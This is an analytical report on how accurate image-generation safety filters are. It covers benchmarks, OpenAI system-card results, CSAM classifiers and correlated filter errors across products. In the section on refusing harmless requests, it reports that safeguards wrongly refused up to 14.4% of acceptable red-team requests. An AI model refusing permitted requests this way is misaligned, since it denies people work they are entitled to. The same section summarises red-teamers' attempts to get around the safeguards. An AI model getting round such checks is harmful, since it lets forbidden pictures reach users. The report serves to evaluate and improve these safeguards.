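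The 59.0% is harder to interpret, because agreement counts misses and false alarms together and the researchers don't report how many of the 400 pictures were unsafe. If 41% were, a checker that never blocked anything would also have agreed 59% of the time. The 89.2% may be close to the highest score these labels allow, because the two annotators had a kappa of 0.786, which would mean they agreed on about 89% of the pictures if half were unsafe.

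Leng and colleagues' sample probably also included many pictures that were easy to classify. When given 50 prompts from posts on 4chan, a message board known for abusive content, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged pictures 80% of the time, often garbled text or meaningless patches. The Moderation API labelled 99.4% of the damaged pictures from unsafe prompts as safe. Qu and colleagues removed such pictures, but a random sample of Leng and colleagues' pictures would include them. A generator that often fails can therefore make a filter look accurate.

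SafeVision scored 92.0% on VisionHarm-T, which consists of pictures from the web, and 91.3% on VisionHarm-C, where most pictures come from the generators Janus Pro, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 2.1. The similar scores are encouraging for a model trained on web pictures, though the two datasets use different categories. On UnsafeBench, SafeVision scored 71.4%, only 1.1 points more than GPT-4o, compared with leads of 8.6 and 15.5 points on the two VisionHarm datasets, which Xu and colleagues created themselves.

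The 71.4% accuracy is close to GPT-4V's F1 of 0.709 on the same benchmark, but accuracy and F1 are different measures. Xu and colleagues also treated UnsafeBench as a multi-category test, in which a model may have to name the right category, while Qu and colleagues asked only whether an image was safe.

The way VisionHarm-T was built also favors SafeVision. Xu and colleagues kept a harmful picture only if four vision-language models all confirmed its category, which removes many ambiguous pictures. One of the four was InternVL2.5 8B, the base model of the larger SafeVision. Another was InternVL2.5 26B, which later scored only 53.4% on the test. It had presumably confirmed the category of most of these harmful pictures when the question named it, but it often failed to pick the right category from the whole list.

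Zhang and colleagues' detector has an even easier task. For each of their 6,432 prompts, people described the visible elements that made the resulting pictures risky, such as a masked man looting jewellery. The detector receives this description with the picture and decides whether the picture contains those elements. This suits its purpose, which is to count how often a generator produces what a risky prompt describes. A filter in a product receives no such description, so the 91.8% figure is weak evidence of how well the same model would work as a filter.

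### How much narrow coverage explains

Zhang and colleagues also used their detector to measure existing filters. They added each filter to Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated two pictures per prompt, and calculated the share of prompts for which at least one risky picture got through. The table gives this share for eight of the benchmark's 14 kinds of risk, and the average for all 14.

| Kind of risk | No filter | LAION's detector | Q16 |
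|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6% | 17.2% | 83.4% |
| Borderline pornography | 92.3% | 10.9% | 83.7% |
| Weapons and conflict | 84.6% | 81.6% | 36.5% |
| Blood | 67.6% | 67.0% | 18.0% |
| Terrifying content | 85.2% | 83.7% | 25.0% |
| Drugs | 74.1% | 72.6% | 24.7% |
| Logos | 73.7% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
| Political figures | 91.4% | 91.2% | 75.7% |
| Average of all 14 | 79.0% | 66.2% | 51.0% |

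LAION's detector was built for sexual content, and there it cut the share from about 95% to 14%. Its average of 66.2% in the bottom row makes it look nearly useless, but about 97% of what remained came from kinds of risk that it was never meant to catch. A perfect pornography filter that ignored everything else would have left an average of 65.4%, less than a point lower.

Counting misses by prompt can also make the filter look worse than counting them by picture. For example, a filter might let through at least one picture on 18% of prompts that each produce two risky pictures. It misses 18% of the pictures if it always passes or blocks both together, but only about 9% if its errors on the two are independent.

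Filters that check the prompt did better on this benchmark. A keyword list alone left 11.9%, and all four filters combined left 8.9%. However, the researchers wrote the keyword list for the benchmark's own categories and had rewritten the prompts to state the risky content clearly.

Coverage probably also explains much of the 59.0% for Stable Diffusion's checker, which covers only sexual content. Leng and colleagues also tested violent, disturbing, hateful and political content. The effect is clearer in another of their experiments, where they ran a filter they call NSFW-detector on pictures from each generator, then used the Moderation API to check the pictures that passed. On one set of detailed unsafe prompts, the filter cut the share of unsafe pictures from 61.3% to 44.3% for Janus Pro, but the share stayed at 30.0% for TokenFlow. TokenFlow can't produce sexually explicit pictures, so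 a filter for sexual content had almost nothing to catch.

Xu and colleagues tested classifiers on six collections of unsafe pictures, each limited to one subject such as weapons or cigarettes. NudeNet scored 43.8% on sexual pictures and exactly zero on the other five collections. The zeros suggest that these collections contain only unsafe pictures, because a classifier that labels everything safe would get credit for any safe ones. If so, the scores are recall, the share of unsafe pictures caught, and a filter that blocked everything would get 100%. SafeVision scored 74% to 97% on the same collections, with no accompanying measure of false alarms.

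Coverage doesn't explain the weak results on hate, because Q16 and GPT-4V both cover that category.

### Pictures from the newest generators

The 500 harmful pictures in *FVH-Bench* come from 11 generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, which can produce readable documents, diagrams and screenshots. Zhu and colleagues chose pictures that are harmful because of what someone can do with them. People reviewed every picture before it counted as harmful. The table omits ShieldGemma 2, whose recall was about equal to its false-alarm rate.

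| Classifier | Input | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | Picture | 1.6% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Picture | 14.6% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Prompt and picture | 43.0% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | Picture | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Shieldstral | Picture | 44.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, general policy | Picture | 49.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, general policy | Picture | 62.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, separate conditions | Picture | 80.4% | 0% |
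| GPT-5.4, separate conditions | Picture | 90.8% | 0% |

Developers built the dedicated guards mainly to detect sex, violence and similar content, so part of their low recall comes from risks the guards weren't built to cover. But Qwen3-VL 8B and GPT-5.4 had a policy that covered all ten of the benchmark's risk areas, and they still missed 50% and 37% of the pictures.

The last two rows use the same models with different questions. For each of five harmful uses, the model checks whether the picture has the relevant content, whether the harm is substantial, and whether the visual form supports it. A picture counts as unsafe if it meets all three conditions for at least one use and the model finds no innocent context. These questions raised the recall of Qwen3-VL 8B by about 31 points without any change to its image encoder. For the additional unsafe pictures it caught, the encoder had evidently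 passed on enough information, but the model had failed to use it when asked a single general question.

Zhu and colleagues wrote both the definition of harm and the conditions that test for it, which probably favours their method. Its accuracy on images and labels produced by others is unknown.

Llama Guard 4's recall nearly tripled when it was given the prompt as well as the image. As with consent, some of the evidence is outside the image. A forged receipt can look like a real one, and the prompt may be the only sign that someone intends to deceive.

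*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compares ShieldGemma with moderation systems from Amazon and OpenAI on generated pictures. In one set of results, ShieldGemma had a recall of 37.2%, the lowest of the three. Its AUC-ROC, the probability that a random unsafe picture scores higher than a random safe one, was 0.79. This is better than chance, which is 0.5, and a lower threshold would catch more unsafe pictures but also raise more false alarms. For pictures of stereotypes, all three systems had AUC-ROC values between 0.46 and 0.49, so no threshold would help. The study suggests that these systems do worse on generated pictures because they learned mainly from real ones (distribution shift). That could be part of the reason, but a stereotype often appears only across many pictures, and a moderation system may have no category for it.

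### When unsafe pictures are rare

Almost all of these tests contain far more unsafe pictures than an ordinary service would meet. Recall and the false-alarm rate carry over to a different mix if the pictures themselves are similar. Precision and F1 do not. If p is the share of pictures that are unsafe:

precision = p · R ÷ (p · R + (1 − p) · A)

Suppose 1 picture in 1,000 is unsafe, and a filter has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, which would be a strong result on any benchmark above. Among 100,000 pictures, 100 are unsafe, and the filter blocks 90 of them. It also blocks 2% of the 99,900 safe pictures, or 1,998. Only 90 of the 2,088 blocked pictures, about 4%, are unsafe.

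| Share of pictures that are unsafe | Unsafe pictures blocked, per 100,000 | Safe pictures blocked, per 100,000 | Share of blocked pictures that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% (generated half of UnsafeBench) | 39,240 | 1,128 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 2,000 | 0.4% |

In UnsafeBench's mix, 97% of the pictures the same filter blocks are unsafe, but if only 1 picture in 1,000 were unsafe, about 96% of the pictures it blocked would be safe. At the 3 billion pictures a week that OpenAI reports, the filter would block about 60 million safe pictures and miss 300,000 unsafe ones every week. Both the 1-in-1,000 share and the filter's error rates are assumptions.

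At that share, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%, or about one safe picture in 1,100, for half of the blocked pictures to be unsafe. None of these benchmarks is large enough to confirm such a rate. Several classifiers flagged none of the 200 harmless pictures in *FVH-Bench*, but a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 1.5% would also flag none about 5% of the time. A classifier with a 0.09% rate would flag only two or three of the 2,870 safe generated pictures in UnsafeBench, too few to distinguish that rate from one twice as high.

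An operator can estimate precision by having people review a sample of blocked pictures. Estimating misses takes much more work, because reviewers have to search the pictures that the filter let through. In the example, the filter misses only ten unsafe pictures per 100,000 generated, so about 1 in every 9,800 pictures that users see is unsafe.

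## What developers report about the filters in their products

Only the company that runs an image generator can check what its filters block and miss among its users' pictures, so everyone else depends on what the company publishes. OpenAI publishes system cards for its image generators, which describe each product's risks and safeguards and include test results for the filters. These results come from prompts that OpenAI designed to produce forbidden pictures, not from ordinary use, so the error rates don't show how often users encounter unsafe pictures.

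### One test, several percentages

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports separate results for the check on the prompt and the check on the finished picture. OpenAI generated pictures from 3,112 prompts and used the consensus of ten judgements by an automated grader to decide which pictures broke OpenAI's policy. It then counted how many of those each check would have caught. OpenAI repeated the test in "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about a request and can use tools before it draws. That mode produced so few violating pictures that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more.

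| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of those, caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Pictures that were safe or caught | 99.1% | 99.2% |

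OpenAI could accurately advertise 87.3%, 96.1% or 99.1% for instant mode, because each measures something different. The image check alone has a recall of 87.3%, which is the only one of the three figures comparable to a classifier's recall in a benchmark. Both checks together have a recall of 96.1%. The 99.1% figure, like Wang and colleagues' safety rate, includes pictures that were harmless to begin with, and it would have been 78.0% with no checks.

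The final figures in the last row are almost identical for the two modes, even though the checks missed 12.5% of violating pictures in thinking mode and 3.9% in instant mode, because thinking mode produced far fewer violating pictures. OpenAI attributes this to training that teaches the model to turn a harmful request into a safe picture. The violating pictures that remain may be less obvious, which would explain why both checks caught a smaller share of them, but OpenAI didn't test this.

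In instant mode, the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 violating pictures that the image check missed, or 69%, compared with 77% overall. In thinking mode, it caught 49 of 107, or 46%, compared with 48% overall. The two checks therefore worked together almost as well as they would have if their errors were unrelated. Because one checks the request and the other checks the picture, this doesn't show how well two image filters would work together.

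All of these figures depend on the grader's judgments. Asking it ten times removes random errors but not a mistake it makes every time. If the grader and both checks overlooked another 100 violating pictures, the true total would be 785, and the combined recall would be 658 ÷ 785 = 84% instead of 96%. OpenAI doesn't say which vision encoders the grader and the image check use. If they share one, they are more likely to overlook the same pictures.

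### Results by category

OpenAI's later card, for Images 2.5, reports results by policy. Each test prompt led to a safe picture, a block, or an unsafe picture that would have reached the user. The table covers eight of the nine categories for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the card's two models. The last column, calculated for this report, is blocked ÷ (blocked + unsafe shown).

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share stopped |
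|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |

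The share stopped is an upper limit, because "blocked" counts every prompt that ended without a picture, even if the picture would have been harmless. The figure covers all the checks together, since the card has no separate figures for the prompt and image checks.

How much the filters block varies widely by category. Nearly nine in ten sexual prompts were blocked. On political prompts, the system usually produced a safe picture, so the filters had little left to stop. The safeguards did worst on wrongdoing, where they let through about 22% of the pictures they needed to stop, although the published figure is only 2.86%.

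Some categories were tested with few prompts. OpenAI doesn't give the number in each, but the extremism percentages fit a set of only 39 prompts, with six pictures blocked and no unsafe ones shown. With so few prompts, the true share that lead to an unsafe picture being shown could be as high as 7%. The wrongdoing percentages fit 245 prompts, with 25 pictures blocked and seven unsafe ones shown, so the true share of unsafe pictures stopped could be anywhere from about 61% to 89%.

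The good result on hate is surprising, because hate was the weakest category for the classifiers in UnsafeBench. OpenAI's safety model is much newer and also considers the prompt, so it may be better. But the labels in this test are automated too, and OpenAI warns that they may contain errors. If the labelling model and the filter both miss a coded hate symbol, the test counts the picture as safe and doesn't record the filter's error.

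OpenAI has reported two different figures for Images 2.0. In the April test, 27 of 3,112 prompts in instant mode (0.87%) led to an unsafe picture that both checks missed. When OpenAI tested Images 2.0 again as the baseline for version 2.5, the share was 1.64%. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in the later card, but it could come from harder prompts or stricter grading. The share for Images 2.5 was 1.09%, which is lower than that baseline, but the change is not statistically significant.

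OpenAI tested the Images 2.0 safety model on 772 pictures that could help someone make a biological weapon or toxin. It reports that recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its text-based safeguards but doesn't publish the numbers, so outsiders can't use the result to estimate how many such pictures the model misses.

### Refusing harmless requests

Neither of these cards reports how often the safeguards refuse a harmless request. Without that figure, high recall is hard to judge.

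An older card, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), reports both kinds of error for the image generator that ChatGPT gained in March 2025. Outside testers tried to get around the safeguards, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into automated tests. With only the blocks on prompts and finished pictures, OpenAI reports that the system avoided forbidden output 95.5% of the time and avoided refusing an acceptable request 94.1% of the time. When the chat model could also refuse requests, the figures were 97.1% and 85.6%. Letting the chat model refuse therefore cut the rate of forbidden output from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised the rate of wrong refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%.

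These requests came from people probing the safeguards, so many of the acceptable ones were probably borderline. Ordinary users would presumably get fewer wrong refusals. The comparison still shows that an added check can increase wrong refusals, an effect the newer cards leave out.

The newer results offer indirect evidence that OpenAI hasn't simply made its filters stricter. Between Images 2.0 and 2.5, the share of test prompts that ended in a block fell from 23.1% to 21.9%, while the share that ended in a safe picture rose from 75.2% to 77.0%. Both changes are statistically significant. But all of these prompts were designed to produce forbidden pictures, so the results don't show how the system handles requests for a beach photograph or a medical diagram.

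### Which encoder is behind the filter

OpenAI describes the model that checks pictures for Images 2.0 and 2.5 as a safety-focused multimodal model trained to reason about content policies. Neither card names the model's vision encoder or the model it was built from, so outsiders can't tell whether it shares an encoder with another company's filter, or whether a customer who adds a second filter would get an independent check.

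CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists "More information needed" for the description, developer and licence, but it names CLIP ViT-L/14 as the parent model. Researchers can use that entry to find other filters built on the same encoder.

A developer may have a security reason not to name the encoder its filter uses. If the encoder is public, anyone can download it and study its weaknesses. The developer could reduce this risk by giving the name only to customers or outside auditors, who could then check whether two filters are related.

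Some products share an entire classifier, not just an encoder, even if they use different image generators. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the model behind its Moderation API, which other developers can use for free. Two apps that rely on it can set different thresholds because the model returns a score for each category, but an unsafe picture that scores near zero would pass in both.

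### Testing for child sexual abuse material

Researchers can download UnsafeBench and test a classifier on it, but no such public test can exist for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that possessing the images is illegal in most jurisdictions. Labelling them also takes experts, and every additional viewing harms the children they show.

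A developer therefore needs help from an organisation that already handles the material. In the United States, the main one is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the national reporting system. OpenAI partnered with NCMEC to train and evaluate its new CSAM classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. Approved organisations can use the classifier for free, but according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), they must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST is a nonprofit that makes open safety tools and worked with OpenAI on the launch.

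Some developers avoid using real abuse images by combining a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, an approach François and colleagues describe. These classifiers can miss an image in which the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit. A classifier trained on confirmed cases can detect other signs. Companies that buy these tools usually can't find out which approach or encoder a vendor uses.

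OpenAI's model card for its CSAM classifier is the first for any such classifier, according to ROOST. The card gives separate results for photographs and AI-generated images, and for different ages, races and sexes. OpenAI reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children and hasn't tested the classifier on video.

The largest published gap in detection rates is between racial groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The cause is unknown. The tags follow US racial categories, which don't measure skin tone, so the figures can't show whether skin tone is the reason.

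Rodriguez and colleagues expect other CSAM classifiers to have similar gaps, because researchers have found such gaps in text moderation and in other image filters. If so, adding a second classifier may help least the children whom the first one protects least. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because the other developers haven't published model cards. François is an author of both articles and the founding president of ROOST, so her praise for the card isn't independent, but the figures in it are unflattering to OpenAI.

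Results from companies that tried the classifier early are harder to compare. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) lists three:

- Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. This is precision at a strict threshold, and it doesn't show how much the classifier missed.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. This is recall, and it doesn't show how many harmless drawings the classifier flagged.
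- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That depends on the company's rules for banning users as well as on the classifier.

### A few suppliers for many companies

François and colleagues count fewer than five commercial classifiers that detect new abuse material. Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API account for the overwhelming majority of platforms' disclosed use. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends the same two tools.

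Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, has ties to at least two developers of image generators. OpenAI has said that it runs Thorn's classifier on content that people upload to its products. Thorn's *Proactive Solution for CSE and CSAM Detection* lists Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, as a customer but doesn't specify which of Thorn's tools it uses. Another company, Hive, sells a classifier that it developed with Thorn. Hive's *CSAM Detection* explains that the software turns each image into an embedding, deletes the image and classifies the embedding, but it doesn't name the encoder. A company that uses both Thorn's and Hive's tools therefore can't tell from this description how independent the two are.

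François and colleagues propose that a trusted organisation such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, keep a secure test set. Developers would submit their classifiers and get back results by type of content and demographic group, without receiving the images. This would make recall and false-alarm rates comparable between products for the first time. To find out whether two classifiers miss the same images, the organisation would also have to compare their verdicts image by image. It could then publish the number of joint misses without releasing the images or naming the encoders.

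## What it means for filters to fail together

To test whether two filters tend to miss the same unsafe images, researchers run both on the same set, count the images both miss, and compare that count with the number expected if their errors were independent. They need the comparison because two poor filters share many misses by chance.

### Joint misses, correlation and the homogenization ratio

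The joint miss rate is the share of unsafe images that every filter in a group labels safe. If two filters each miss 10% of unsafe images and their errors are independent, their joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

The error correlation measures how far the filters depart from independence. Give each unsafe image a 1 if the filter misses it and a 0 if the filter catches it, then correlate the two filters' lists. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are independent, and 1 means that the filters miss exactly the same images. With m₁ and m₂ for the miss rates and ρ for the correlation:

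joint miss rate = m₁ · m₂ + ρ × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

When both miss rates are 10%, the square root is 0.09, so a correlation of 0.6 gives a joint miss rate of 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 unsafe images.

| Correlation | Both catch | Only A misses | Only B misses | Both miss | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 864 | 36 | 36 | 64 | 6.4 |
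| 1 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Each filter misses 100 images in every row.

The last column is the homogenization ratio, which comes from Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*. They studied people who get a bad outcome from every system they deal with, such as a job applicant whom every employer's software rejects. With f₁ to fₙ for the failure rates of n systems:

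homogenization ratio = share of cases in which all n fail ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)

A ratio of 1 means that the systems fail together as often as chance predicts. The measure divides by the rate expected by chance because inaccurate systems share many failures anyway. It is also meant to identify people whom all systems fail when overall accuracy is high.

In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the ratio for the prompt check and image check is 1.36 in instant mode, with a correlation of 0.08, and 1.04 in thinking mode.

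### How these measures can mislead

The ratio depends heavily on the miss rate. If two filters both have miss rate m and their errors have correlation ρ, the ratio is 1 + ρ(1 − m) ÷ m. When ρ is 0.6, the ratio is 60.4 for filters that miss 1% of unsafe images, 6.4 for filters that miss 10%, and 1.6 for filters that miss 50%. A higher ratio therefore doesn't always mean that the filters' errors are more strongly correlated.

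A ratio near 1 can also be uninformative when one filter misses almost everything. ShieldGemma 2 missed 94.4% of the harmful pictures in *FVH-Bench*, so its ratio with any other filter on those pictures can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.944 = 1.06. The pair would look independent even if their misses overlapped as much as possible.

The correlation can also be misleading when the miss rates differ. If one filter misses 10% of unsafe images and another misses 40%, including all of the first filter's misses, the weaker filter adds no protection. The correlation between their misses is still only 0.41, because it can reach 1 only when the miss rates are equal. Reports of a correlation or a ratio should therefore include the joint miss rate and each filter's own miss rate.

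Two filters' errors can be correlated across a mix of safe and unsafe images even when they are independent within each group. Suppose half the test images are unsafe, and each filter misses 40% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. With independent errors in each group, the correlation across all the images is still 0.22, because both filters make most of their errors on the unsafe half, so misses and false alarms need separate calculations.

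Results by category also can't show whether two filters miss the same images. Suppose each filter misses half of the hateful pictures and half of the violent ones. Their joint miss rate would be 50% if they missed the same half of each category and zero if they missed opposite halves. Bommasani and colleagues use a similar example with four people to show that systems can look independent when compared by group and still fail the same individuals.

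### How many filters five filters are worth

The effective number of filters converts a correlation into a count. With n filters and a correlation of ρ between every pair:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Five filters with a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.5 are equivalent to 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.7 independent filters. Ten are equivalent to 1.8, and however many are added, the number stays below 1 ÷ ρ = 2.

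The formula comes from the variance of an average. For each unsafe image, the average of the filters' 0s and 1s is the share of filters that missed it. If the errors are independent and each filter's list of 0s and 1s has variance v, the variance of that average is v ÷ n. If every pair of filters has correlation ρ, this variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ. The effective number is the number of independent filters whose average would have the same variance.

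*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) uses the same formula with the mean of all the pairwise correlations. In the study, language models judged which of two written answers was better. The main group had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompt styles each. On 1,133 pairs of answers, the mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.206, so the ten were equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5 independent judges.

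The formula assumes that the filters have similar miss rates and that one average correlation describes every pair reasonably well. It also describes an average, but an operator who blocks an image if any filter flags it needs to know how often all the filters miss the same image, which pairwise correlations don't determine.

For example, suppose five filters each miss 1,200 of 12,000 unsafe images, and any two of them share 660 misses, so every pairwise correlation is 0.5. If every pair misses the same 660 images, 5.5% of the unsafe images get past all five filters. But each group of four filters could instead share 220 misses that the fifth catches. Every pair would still share 660 misses, but no image would get past all five. The effective number is 1.7 in both cases.

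Hossain and colleagues likewise warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In one experiment, they reversed the reference answers on some pairs so that the answer a group of biased judges already favoured became the wrong one. As they increased the share of reversed pairs to 20%, the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, so the judges appeared more independent. But the accuracy of decisions with at least a three-quarters majority fell from 90% with 5% of the pairs reversed to 79% with 20% reversed.

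### One product or many companies

Filters can fail together inside one product or across many companies, and the consequences differ.

A product that runs several filters usually blocks an image if any of them flags it, so an unsafe image gets through only when every filter misses it. Correlated false alarms reduce the number of safe images blocked. If two filters each flag 2% of safe images, together they block almost 4% when their false alarms are independent but only 2.8% when the correlation is 0.6. The ideal pair would miss different unsafe images and wrongly flag the same safe ones.

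When many companies use similar filters, the filters don't back each other up, because each company decides on its own whether to block a picture. Suppose someone submits a picture to ten websites whose filters each miss 10% of unsafe pictures and wrongly block 2% of safe ones.

| | Ten independent filters | The same filter everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sites that show an unsafe picture | 1 | 1 |
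| Chance that at least one site shows it | 65% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten show it | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Chance that all ten block a safe picture | Practically zero | 2% |

When sites use different filters, someone who needs only one outlet for an unsafe picture is more likely to find it. With a shared filter, most unsafe pictures appear nowhere, but any picture that passes once passes everywhere. A shared filter is worst for an artist whose harmless painting it wrongly blocks, because no other site will accept the painting. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the harm of a rejection depends on whether the person has alternatives, and is most severe when every decision-maker rejects them. They were writing about jobs, education and credit, where exclusion usually harms a person much more than having a picture blocked.

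### The monoculture argument from hiring

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They show that this can make decisions worse on average in normal conditions, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than what each decision-maker used before. This is in addition to the more common worry that a shared algorithm will fail everywhere at once when conditions change.

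In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. The paper uses the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. A firm's own evaluator, with a factor of 2, ranks the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, while the algorithm, with a factor of 2.15, does so 59.5% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

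| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.6 | 61.7 |

A firm gets more by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it and get 61.7 each. They would have had 62.1 each if both had kept their own evaluators. The loss falls on the firm that hires second, because it has to take the shared ranking's second choice. With its own ranking, it could often hire its own first choice, which is better on average.

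The result depends on two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. A firm must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but some other models don't. In one, sharing makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates, a firm does better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. In one of the paper's examples, with three candidates, the loss is only about 4%.

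This argument doesn't apply directly to image moderation, because only one firm can hire a given candidate, while any number of websites can show the same picture. If a website switches to a more accurate filter, its decisions improve without changing those of other sites. If ten sites replace independent filters that miss 10% of unsafe pictures with a shared one that misses 8%, the average number of sites that show an unsafe picture falls from 1 to 0.8. No site has to settle for a second choice because another site took its first, so the loss that Kleinberg and Raghavan describe doesn't arise.

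Websites do affect each other in ways the hiring model doesn't cover. Someone whose picture one site blocks may try another, so one company's filter can change the mix of pictures that others receive. The more familiar worries about monoculture apply directly to moderation. A shared filter can reject the same harmless picture everywhere, and a new style of generated image can defeat every company's filter at the same time.

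### Four causes of correlated errors

A high correlation doesn't show that two filters share an encoder, because at least four things can produce it.

| Cause | How it makes errors coincide | What a test can change |
|---|---|---|
| Images that are hard for any model | Most filters miss the same blurry, crowded or ambiguous images | Compare filters on equally hard images |
| Shared labels | Filters learn the same labelling mistakes, or one wrong test label counts against all of them | Have other people label the images again |
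| Shared training data | The same kinds of unsafe image are missing from every filter's training | Train each filter on separate images |
| Shared encoder | The embedding omits the same detail for every head | Replace one filter's encoder |

Two filters' errors can be substantially correlated just because some images are harder to classify than others. Suppose a fifth of unsafe images are hard, and each filter misses 40% of those but only 2.5% of the rest. Each filter then misses 10% overall. If their errors are independent within each group, both filters miss 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.025² = 3.25% of unsafe images. That is 3.25 times the 1% expected if their errors were independent overall, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25.

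Shared labels matter in training as well as in testing. Two developers who take their labels from the same classifier or team teach their filters the same mistakes, even if they collect different images.

Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of shared training data by training simple models on loan and census records. The models predicted several things about the same people, such as whether someone had a job and whether they had health insurance. In one version, the models for the different tasks learned from the same people's records, and in the other, from separate samples of the same size. The individual error rates were almost identical, but the models with shared data generally, though not always, had a higher homogenization ratio. The researchers caution that the number of people whom every model fails can vary a lot between runs.

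*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains how a gap in shared data affects every model trained on it. When all the models are wrong on the same input, the paper calls this a conjunctive error. Suppose 1 in 1,000 unsafe images shows a particular hate symbol, and five developers train on the same 1,000 unsafe images. The chance that none of the images shows the symbol is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and then none of the five filters has an example to learn from. If each developer collects its own 1,000 images, the chance that all five collections lack the symbol is 0.37⁵, or about 0.7%. Retraining a filter from a different random starting point doesn't help, because the symbol is still missing from the data. Tripling the size of the shared collection would reduce the chance of a gap to about 5%.

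Training classifiers on the same data doesn't always give them strongly correlated errors. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained seven kinds of image classifier on the same 2,000 pictures of everyday objects and compared their errors on 500 others. Classifiers with similar designs made strongly correlated errors, but the errors of two convolutional networks, which scan images with small filters, were only weakly correlated with those of the other classifiers. The networks were small and the researchers didn't try to make them accurate, so the result may not apply to large pre-trained encoders.

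Buying filters from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent either. Hossain and colleagues tested three judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. With three Gemini models added, errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies (0.42) as among the Gemini models (0.40).

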